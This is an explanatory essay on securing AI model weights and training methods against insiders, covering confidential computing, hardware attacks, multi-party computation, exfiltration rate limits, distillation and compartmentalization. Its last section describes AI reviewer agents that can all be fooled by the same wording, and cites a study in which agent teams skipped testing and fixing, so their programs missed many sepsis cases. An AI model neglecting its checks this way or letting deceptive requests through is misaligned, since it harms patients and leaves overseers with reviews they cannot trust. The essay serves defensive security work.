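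Not every chip supports confidential computing. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1 published after November 2025, reported that Google's chips did not yet support it, and noted that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip they run on. If Google's chips still lack this support, an insider could look for a copy of the weights there instead of on the protected machines.

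### What someone standing next to the machine can do

An attack published in October 2025 defeats these protections for anyone who can open up the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a device they built to observe the traffic between a processor and its memory. They spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand equipment, whereas earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

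Even on machines with all the latest security updates, the researchers could work out secret keys from the encrypted data on that connection, including the key an Intel processor uses for attestation. An attacker with that key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. The researchers also passed Nvidia's check while running AI programs without protection.

The attackers didn't have to break into the Nvidia chip itself. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's design, explains that the main processor's protected area holds the sensitive data before it reaches the AI chip and controls how that chip is configured, so anyone who defeats the main processor can undermine both.

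Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier but worked on an older type of memory (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel (2025) responded that its product is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. According to Chuang and colleagues, AMD takes the same position, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider to guard the building, but much less helpful to an AI company that worries about the provider's own technicians. The company still has to trust whoever can open the server, even though confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

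The attack also shows that a valid signature isn't enough. If the key server gives the weights' key to any machine with a genuine-looking attestation, an attacker could get the key with one tampered server anywhere in the world. The company can reduce this risk by listing the individual processors it has installed in guarded buildings and refusing all others. Chuang and colleagues report that some cryptocurrency projects have begun to do this. A technician inside one of those buildings could still attack a listed machine, so the company also needs cameras, inspections and a rule that nobody works on the servers alone.

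Confidential computing still makes the weights harder to steal. An administrator who may otherwise be able to copy them from his desk has to go to the data centre, open a server and attach equipment to it without anyone noticing.

Physical attacks may eventually need less contact with the hardware. *Kraken* (2026) reports detecting electromagnetic signals from a consumer graphics card at a distance while it ran a language model. The paper describes this as a proof of concept, and detecting a signal falls far short of extracting a terabyte of weights. RAND's higher security levels already call for keeping untrusted devices out of the room.

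### A sealed box that runs the model

The internet's root key is safer than a key on an ordinary server because it is kept in hardware security modules that can sign with it but are built not to release it. RAND proposed a similar device for models at its highest security level. The complete weights would exist only inside a tamper-proof enclosure that accepts questions and returns answers.

The device would also allow limited forms of fine-tuning, in which the owner trains a finished model a little further. The forms would be limited because a flexible training interface could be used to leak the weights. The device would allow no other operations, so an engineer couldn't export the weights, inspect them or run his own program on them, even if every colleague and the chief executive approved. The circuits would enforce these limits, whereas confidential computing relies on people to approve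 the right program.

The device is attractive because, unlike every other rule in RAND's list, it doesn't depend on somebody applying it correctly. RAND considers it far more robust than its other measures. But researchers who study how a model works need to look at the weights. RAND would have them work on a separate copy, on a network with no connection to the outside world and a limit of 50 gigabytes a month on everything that leaves it. Insiders working with that copy could still read the weights.

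In 2024 RAND knew of no tamper-proof module for model weights. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still listed one as something to design and build. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among the field's priorities and confidential computing fourth.

Size is probably the main difficulty. The root key is short enough for a small device to store and use, but a frontier model needs many chips with fast connections between them and a lot of cooling. A company with millions of customers needs many copies of this hardware. RAND left open how the devices would pass weights to each other when the company wanted to add capacity. If one device can send its weights to another, a thief would try to imitate the receiving device.

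One approach is to secure the whole building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes data centres built only for running finished models. The design separates the systems inside from each other and uses data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. The design is for new buildings, so it won't help a company that has to protect a model this year.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that a start-up called Taalas makes chips with one model's weights built permanently into the circuits, mainly for speed. They produce about 17,000 tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an ordinary AI chip. Nobody can send such a chip over the internet, but a thief who carried it away would have a working model, and the owner couldn't revoke the thief's access. The manufacturer would also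 need the weights to make the chip, so another company's staff would become insiders.

### Computing with shares

Secure multi-party computation would do for the whole model what threshold cryptography does for a key. Each holder has a share of every weight, as in the schemes described earlier, and the holders run the model together without combining their shares.

A model mostly multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. Addition is easy because each holder can add his own shares, but multiplication is harder. Suppose that on the 17-hour clock the weight is 5 and the input is 3, and two holders each have a share of both numbers. If each holder multiplied his own two shares, the sum of their results would be wrong because it would leave out each holder's weight share times the other's input share.

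The usual solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers prepared in advance. A helper picks two, here 4 and 1, and gives the holders shares of both numbers and of their product.

| | Holder 1's share | Holder 2's share | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Input | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| First random number | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Second random number | 10 | 8 | 1 |
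| Product of the random numbers | 15 | 6 | 4 |

The holders first work out how far the weight is from the first random number. Holder 1 announces 9 − 10 = −1 and holder 2 announces 13 − 11 = 2, so the difference is 1. In the same way, they find that the input differs from the second random number by 2. These differences reveal nothing about the weight or the input, since neither holder knows the random numbers.

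The weight is 4 + 1 and the input is 1 + 2, so their product is

(4 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 15

The holders know the two differences and have shares of everything else, so each can work out his part alone:

- holder 1: 15 + 1 × 10 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 2 = 47, which is 13 on the clock
- holder 2: 6 + 1 × 8 + 2 × 11 = 36, which is 2 on the clock

(Only one of them adds the final 1 × 2.) The two results add up to 15, the correct answer, and they are also shares, so the holders can use them in the next step. The holders need new random numbers for every multiplication. The helper also has to be honest, because if he told holder 1 that the first random number was 4, holder 1 could add the difference of 1 and learn the weight.

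AI chips are good at multiplying large tables, and they can do it with shares too. The steps between multiplications, such as replacing every negative number with zero, are much slower with shares. Holder 1's share, 9, could belong to any number, so he can't tell whether the hidden number is negative. To find out without revealing the number, the holders have to do a long series of small calculations, which use a lot of prepared material.

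*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) gives an idea of the computation and data required. Its model predicts how drugs bind to proteins and is tiny compared with chatbots. One prediction takes 12,624 comparisons with 63 levels of calculation each, and each of the two servers needs more than 10 megabytes of data prepared in advance. The comparisons take most of the time even on fast chips.

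In 2023 a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one word-piece with a language model of 7 billion weights. Newer systems are much faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) ran BERT-large, a 2018 language model with about 340 million weights, on two servers, each with a recent Nvidia chip. It processed a passage of 128 word-pieces in about 3.0 seconds, while the best earlier system of its kind took 4.0 seconds. The servers exchanged about 2.4 gigabytes of data and used up about 37 gigabytes of material prepared in advance.

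Ordinary processing of the same passage takes roughly 80 billion arithmetic operations, which a modern AI chip can do in a few milliseconds, so the shared version is something like a thousand times slower. A service that handled a million such passages a day would need 37 million gigabytes of fresh random material daily. BERT-large can't hold a conversation, and Kimi K3 has about 8,000 times as many weights.

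Researchers can also compute directly on encrypted data, which requires less communication between the parties. *ENSI* (2025) tested this on a language model with 700 million weights, far smaller than a frontier model.

The guarantee is very strong, since an insider who controls one server learns nothing, however long he stays. But it requires holders who won't collude. If one company runs both servers, the same administrator may have access to both, and the thousandfold overhead adds very little protection. For now, the method makes sense for small models and for short calculations on very sensitive data.

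### Several organisations with one model

Separate organisations could each hold different layers of a model and pass the results along. Petals, a system for running models on volunteers' computers, does this over the internet and has reached a slow but usable speed of about six word-pieces a second with a model of 70 billion weights. But each participant can read the weights it holds, so one who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names can eventually collect them all.

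Pluralis Research is a company that wants strangers to train models together and share the income. If any participant could take the finished model, nobody would pay to use the shared one. To prevent this, the company's paper *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that keeps changing the pieces of the model so that old pieces no longer fit new ones.

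Suppose two people each hold one piece of a model. The first piece multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies the result by 4, so together they multiply by 12. The holders pick a random number, say 2. The first holder multiplies his weight by it and gets 6, and the second divides his by it and gets 2, so the model still multiplies by 12. Next time they pick 5, and the weights become 30 and 0.4. A thief who copied the first piece before this change and the second piece after it has 6 and 0.4, so his model multiplies by 2.4 instead of 12.

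In a real model, each piece handles thousands of numbers at once, and the holders use a large random table instead of a single number. They discard the table after each change. This resembles the renewal of shares described earlier, except that each piece is still a working part of the model, while a share reveals nothing.

A participant present for a change knows the table that links the old pieces to the new ones. The holders in the proposed system therefore make a change every 30 seconds, and newcomers wait a minute before they receive a piece.

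Long and colleagues tested the idea on two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models worked as well as before, as long as the holders kept a high-precision copy of their pieces to keep rounding errors from building up. The changes added about 3% to the running time and 10% to the memory use.

The researchers then combined layers from different times, as a thief would. The result was no better than a model with random weights. Repairing it with further training took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train an equally good model from scratch. If the same were true of a model that cost $200 million to train, the thief would still have to spend about $120 million.

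I would not rely on that figure for a large model. The test mixed up every layer, but in practice one holder would probably have a block of many layers that still fit together. A thief with a few large blocks might then have much less to repair. A wealthy competitor would also value a 40% saving.

Collusion is the bigger weakness. If the holders of all the pieces copy them at the same moment, they can combine the copies into the full model. Pluralis assigns the pieces at random and assumes that most participants are honest and that no group controls more than a small part of the computers. By its formula, the chance that a group collects a full set depends on its share of the computers raised to the power of the number of pieces. With 16 pieces, a group that doubles its share becomes about 65,000 times as likely to succeed. The system is therefore very safe against small groups but quickly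 becomes unsafe against larger ones. One person who secretly runs many of the computers poses the same risk as a large group.

The researchers simulated the participants on a single machine, so the 3% doesn't include the delays of a real network. They also acknowledge that a model is hard to inspect or switch off if nobody holds all of it. A group of known organisations could at least agree on who may stop it. If three universities each held a third of the layers, any one of them could stop the model by disconnecting its computers, but it would need the other two to take the whole model.

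### Choosing between them

| Arrangement | Who could still get all the weights | Extra cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary division over many chips | Anyone who administers the machines | None | Standard practice |
| Confidential computing | People who approve the program, the chip makers, or someone who can open a server | 1–3% when well configured | Available on some chips, with AI companies still introducing it |
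| Sealed device for models | Its manufacturer, or whoever loads the weights | Unknown | Not built |
| Multi-party computation | Holders who collude, or one holder and a dishonest helper | Roughly a thousand times slower | Works for small models |
| Pluralis's changing pieces | A group that holds every piece at about the same time | About 3%, plus network delays | Simulated with models of up to 1 billion weights |

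Only confidential computing is both affordable and nearly ready for a frontier model. It keeps most staff from accessing the weights, but it isn't split knowledge, because a single program holds all of them. The people who approve that program and those who work on the servers could still reach the weights, and a company can apply a two-person rule to both groups.

Confidential computing helps less with the copy that researchers use. Gekker and colleagues report that most current work on it is about serving customers, although training involves the same secrets. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 10–13% when they trained models on eight protected chips. At that rate, a $200 million training run would cost over $20 million more. Some companies may decide to pay that, but their researchers would also have to stop opening the weights whenever they were curious, which might be harder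 to accept.

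## Where can an insider with partial access still obtain the whole?

Even where a company uses confidential computing and a two-person rule, an insider may have access to part of a model or be able to take out a little data at a time. He may then find a way to collect the rest, though in some cases the part he has will be enough.

### A quarter of the weights

RAND warns that a thief with only a quarter of a model's weights might gain dangerous capabilities, but does not present this as an experimental result. It bases the warning on a common design called a mixture of experts, in which many of the weights are in parallel blocks called experts and the model uses only a few experts for each word. A model with some of its experts missing might therefore still be useful.

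The closest experiments removed whole layers from smaller models. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights, removing the layers that seemed to contribute least and then briefly training the rest to repair the damage. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the Llama 2 models did almost as well as before until about half of their layers were gone, when their scores suddenly fell to the level of guessing. Qwen models reached that point after losing only 20%. Scores on reasoning tests fell however few layers the researchers removed.

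*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in several models that were retrained after a quarter of their layers were removed. A Llama model with 8 billion weights kept nearly 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required a written answer, such as a maths solution or a computer program. Training aimed at school maths problems raised its score on them from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below the original model's 79.3%. The researchers mostly used one AI chip and don't claim that a full repair is impossible, so a thief who can afford more chips might do better.

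*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports strong capabilities on reasoning tasks even with half of a model removed. The choice of tests may partly explain the disagreement, since picking an answer from a list is easier than working one out.

These researchers all started with a complete model and chose what to remove, but a thief has only the parts he can reach. He is probably worse off if he lacks the early layers, because every later layer depends on them. Shrestha and colleagues also repaired their models using answers from the complete original. A thief would have to get those answers from the company's own service.

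None of the experiments tested the case that worries RAND, in which the thief has a quarter of a very large mixture-of-experts model. But they show that a piece of a model can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on which piece it is and what the thief wants to do with it. A company therefore can't assume that half of a model is only half as dangerous as all of it. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) similarly questions the security of designs that put only some of a model's layers inside protected hardware.

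The safeguard is to encrypt the whole file before dividing it, as in Krawczyk's method. If staff have to work with a readable piece, the company should guard that piece as carefully as the complete model. Very small pieces may be an exception, since RAND doubts that 1% of the weights would be of much use, although it says this could change.

### Where the parts come together

The weights usually have to come together wherever a model runs. RAND considers five settings: training, research, use by the company's staff, the service for customers, and machines on which another organisation runs the model. Each may have its own copy of the weights, so a thief needs only the least protected copy.

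Training produces many more copies. Engineers regularly save the unfinished model as a "checkpoint", so that they can resume from that point if a machine fails. If a company saves one a day and keeps those from the last month of training, it has about 30 extra files, and the latest are nearly as valuable as the finished model. Its backup system may copy them again. Engineers may think of checkpoints as temporary files and protect them less carefully than the version that customers use.

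Debugging tools are another weak point. RAND notes that popular software for finding faults in models or studying how they work gives its users full access to the weights. An engineer may have permission only to find out why a model is slow, but the tool he uses can read all the weights.

RAND's alternative is to give staff narrower tools. Someone who only needs answers can send text to the model and get text back. A researcher who is training the model further can send numbers through it and get back the information needed to improve it, without seeing the weights. The security team also has to consider repeated use, because an engineer who could run a function that returns a single weight as many times as he liked could eventually read out the whole model.

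A company that keeps only a few central copies of its model weights, as RAND recommends, still has to check that no others exist. For security level 4, RAND suggests running software that continually tries to send data out from inside the protected area, so that the security team can find gaps before a thief does.

A company can also leave a fake copy of the weights on a server nobody has reason to use, and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens the copy. Many experts think such decoys are ineffective. They seem particularly weak against insiders, since an engineer who works with the real files every week has no need to look for another copy.

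### People who control the rules

Suppose a company requires two of 12 engineers to approve every copy of the weights, and one administrator maintains the list of 12. The administrator can add two accounts that he controls, use them to approve his own request, and so copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

The number of people who must turn before the weights leak is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

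- how many it takes to satisfy the rule
- how many it takes to change the rule
- how many it takes to bypass it

If one administrator can install an altered program on the machine that uses a key, requiring three of five keyholders protects the key no better than requiring one. Ronin had a similar problem when it left an old signing permission in place.

RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the two-person rule for changes to sensitive code, for example by using commands that force a change through, accessing the files directly or exploiting flaws in the approval software. The 24-hour delay at level 4 covers changes to the code that controls access to the weights. Without this delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change at night, approve it and use it before anyone came to work.

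Changing the list of approvers should likewise take at least as many people as copying the weights, and at least one of them should be someone who doesn't benefit from being on the list. The company also needs records that administrators can add to but not edit. RAND proposes doing this by sending the records over a one-way link to a separate network. It also recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of the security software and frequently comparing it with the software that is running. Most differences will be honest mistakes, but these can also create vulnerabilities.

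A senior manager, such as the chief executive, may have no access to the weights but can still pressure the people who do, or dismiss someone who refuses a request. RAND describes attacks in which outsiders gain influence over a company through an investment, or in which its leaders knowingly cooperate. It recommends vetting investors and giving the security team a veto over decisions that would weaken protection. Staff should also know how to report suspected illegitimate access outside the company, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

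### Copying a little at a time

An insider who is allowed to take some data out may also use that permission to remove the weights slowly. The main defence is an output-rate limit, which caps how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights.

Anthropic's version checks for unusual amounts of outgoing traffic and can block it. The company hopes eventually to set the limits low enough that it would probably catch a thief before the theft was complete, even if the thief had broken into many of its other systems. To introduce the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which has helped it detect other problems.

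In one example of a limit given by RAND, researchers may run any program on the weights, but each can take out only one gigabyte (GB) of results a month, and at most 50 accounts have this allowance. The table shows how long it would take to remove a one-terabyte (1,000 GB) model.

| What the thief copies | Size | With one account | With all 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at 16 bits each | 1,000 GB | 83 years | 20 months |
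| All the weights, at 4 bits each | 250 GB | 21 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the weights, at 4 bits each | 62.5 GB | 5 years | About 5 weeks |

The second row assumes the thief rounds the weights from 16 bits to four. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, but models with four-bit weights still work reasonably well. The third row adds RAND's warning about a quarter of the weights, which nobody has shown to be true of a frontier model. If it is true, the two reductions together make the copy 16 times smaller.

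RAND therefore recommends that companies setting a limit assume a model is at most a tenth of its actual size, and preferably smaller, because thieves may find other ways to shrink it. The right reduction also depends on how the company stores its weights. The published version of Kimi K3 already uses only about 4.5 bits per weight, so rounding the weights further would not shrink it much.

A single researcher poses little danger under this limit. Five working together could take 62.5 GB in just over a year, about as long as Linwei Ding spent uploading files from Google before anyone noticed. An output-rate limit gives the company time to discover a theft, but the company still has to monitor for one.

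Limiting how much each person can take out is not enough without a limit on the total. RAND suggests keeping everything that leaves such a system below, for example, 1% of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model this is 10 GB, and at that rate even the smallest copy in the table would take more than six years to remove. Without a cap on the total, 50 people who each used RAND's full monthly allowance could take out 600 GB a year, 60 times as much, so the model would be much less safe than the figure of 83 years implies.

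Fifty researchers are very unlikely to all agree to steal a model. But an outsider who broke into the company's network might control many of their accounts. He might also recruit several people who don't know about each other. RAND points out that a recruiter needn't reveal who he works for and can give each employee a story that fits his beliefs. One might think he is helping to expose a dangerous company, while another thinks he is being paid to test a new product. Like the players in the dice experiment, these people don't have to trust each other or discuss the plan.

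RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases other people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. A company can benefit from what colleagues notice only if its staff know whom to tell and expect a sensible response.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output-rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would do little good and severely disrupt legitimate work. The second group has a point about services for customers. If a model gives ten million answers a day of five kilobytes each, 50 GB leaves the company's systems daily. RAND's example for level 4 is a physical limit of 5% of the model's size per year for each protected installation, which is 50 GB a year for a one-terabyte model. The company would need several hundred installations to serve its customers,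 or a much looser limit. RAND accepts that setting the threshold needs more research.

The limits are easier to apply to research. One gigabyte of plain text is roughly a thousand long novels, and few researchers need to take that much home each month.

### Learning from the model's answers

Every answer a model gives carries a little information about its weights. A competitor can use the answers to work out some of the weights (extraction) or to train another model to behave similarly (distillation).

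Extraction has so far recovered only small parts of commercial models. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the service available to ordinary customers to reconstruct the final layer of two older OpenAI models, but they could not recover the rest. RAND lists extraction among the ways to steal a model, but its experts agreed that its feasibility was very uncertain. Defences include limiting how many answers an account can request and slightly altering the numerical scores that some services return with their answers.

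Distillation is more practical because the imitator doesn't need to know the weights. He collects answers from the original model, the "teacher", and trains a "student" to give similar ones. Developers also do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Shrestha and colleagues used the same idea to repair their shortened models with answers from the originals.

The result is an imitation, because many different sets of weights can produce the same answers. In the earlier example of a model in two pieces, weights of 3 and 4 multiply the input by 12, and so do weights of 6 and 2. A customer who sees only the answers can't tell which pair the owner uses, but either pair will do if he only wants to multiply by 12. A real student model also differs from its teacher on questions that its training didn't cover. It may have picked up the teacher's skill at programming without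 its knowledge of medicine or its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

One published model is a rough guide to how much ability an imitation can lose. Its makers removed half of the layers from a Llama model and trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens, with the original as teacher. When Shrestha and colleagues tested it after some further training, it kept 49% of the baseline score on school maths problems and 34% on a programming test. It had started with half of the original's weights, an advantage that an outside imitator wouldn't have. But it was also deliberately small, so a competitor with a large model of its own could expect better results. Shrestha and colleagues treat the case only as suggestive.

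A distilled model may still be good enough to take customers from the original. The imitator needs computing power and usually a capable model to start from, so distillation doesn't give a small criminal group the immediate benefit that stolen weights would. It does help companies that already build models, much as a chemist's analysis of Coca-Cola would be most useful to another drinks company.

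Divided custody can't prevent distillation, because the imitator works without access to the weights, so a company has to watch how people use the service. RAND recommends looking for unusual numbers and types of questions, and adding up each customer's activity over many short sessions. It also recommends comparing customers, because an imitator may spread his questions over hundreds of accounts. The company can then refuse to answer or suspend the accounts.

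An employee may be able to avoid all this, because companies often let staff use models before release, and an internal version may have no monitoring and no limit on the number of questions. RAND says that, for sufficiently capable models, no access route should bypass the limits and monitoring. A researcher who needs ten million answers can request them, and a colleague can then check what they are for.

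### A secret that fits in someone's head

The comparison with Coca-Cola's recipe works best for the methods a company uses to build its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report from July, examines how to protect this knowledge. The report's "insights" include ways to design a model, prepare its training data, improve it after training and run it more cheaply.

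Knowledge of better training methods is very valuable. According to the report, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can apply a better training method to every model he builds from then on, whereas stolen weights give him only one model. To use the method himself, he needs chips, data and skilled engineers, just as someone who stole a drinks recipe would need a factory. He can also sell the method to a company that already has these resources.

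Although some insights take thousands of lines of code to convey, others take only a few sentences. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted said that a major discovery could leak through an overheard telephone call or a chat at a party. An output-rate limit can't prevent this. An employer also can't delete an idea from an engineer's memory when he leaves, a problem Bimbo faced with its muffin recipe.

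Split knowledge is therefore more useful here than it is for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it compartmentalization and make it the central principle of their report. The company divides its methods into areas, and staff learn only what their work requires. At the higher security levels, no single insider should be able to get all of the methods.

They illustrate this with an imaginary company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen works in another team, which chooses the training data, and she needs to know how the new method depends on that data. The report describes what happens at each of its five levels for protecting insights:

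| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What a thief who takes over her account can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the full method in the other team's files | The full method, and other teams' methods too |
| 2 | The other team's leader sends her a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
| 3 | She gets an edited summary through a channel that records the transfer and raises an alert | The same, but attempts to collect more leave a trail |
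| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, and a leaked copy can be traced to her |
| 5 | Staff in a separate building prepare the summary, and it reaches her on a storage device under a two-person rule | The same, with no network connection to the other team |

From level 2 onwards, Dr Chen is in much the same position as the manager of a Coca-Cola syrup plant, who doesn't know what is in 7X.

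Someone who asks for enough summaries may be able to work out the method, so the report recommends watching for people who request material from many areas. Somebody also has to understand how the areas fit together, and that person is as great a risk as the seven Bimbo executives who knew all three muffin secrets. Researchers often get ideas by combining work from different fields, so strict divisions could slow the discoveries they are meant to protect. The experts largely agreed that the strictest measures would be expensive, but disagreed about when they would be worth it.

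The report also includes travel rules. Unlike Coca-Cola's ban on shared flights, they are meant to prevent betrayal. At the highest level, staff who know the most sensitive methods need the company's permission to visit places where a foreign government might try to recruit them.

### When the holders are pieces of software

AI agents complicate all of these safeguards, because a company can create many of them at once and they may all behave alike. For example, if a researcher runs 100 agents and each has its own account with RAND's monthly allowance of one gigabyte, together they can remove 100 GB a month. At that rate, removing the smallest copy in the earlier table would take about 19 days. The company should count all the agents' output against the researcher's single allowance and against the limit on the total.

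Agents can also weaken the divisions between teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with access to most of a company's code may reveal one team's methods to a member of another. Dr Chen might ask it an innocent question about training data and get the complete recipe. An assistant should be able to read only what the person using it may read, even if this makes it less helpful.

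A company might have several AI agents review each request for the weights. If they are all copies of the same model, they aren't independent, as the head counts in the first section require. If one in 20 dishonest requests has wording that fools every copy, even ten reviewers will let through at least 5% of dishonest requests.

Agents in a team may also leave problems to each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. In one task, the agents were told to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both.

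With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix problems they found. These differences in behaviour statistically accounted for most of the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap for the same model was only about three points, so a good result on one task does not reliably predict a good result on another.

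Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did a shared group chat. The best results came when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone before the work began.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and did not test the custody of model weights. A program that has to balance lives against costs is also quite different from a request to copy a file. But a similar failure is easy to imagine among agents that review such requests. One agent might check the engineer's identity, another the size of the file, and a third whether the destination is on the approved list. All three could approve the request without asking why the engineer needs to send the weights out. A company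 that uses agents this way should make a named employee responsible for that question, with the authority to refuse.
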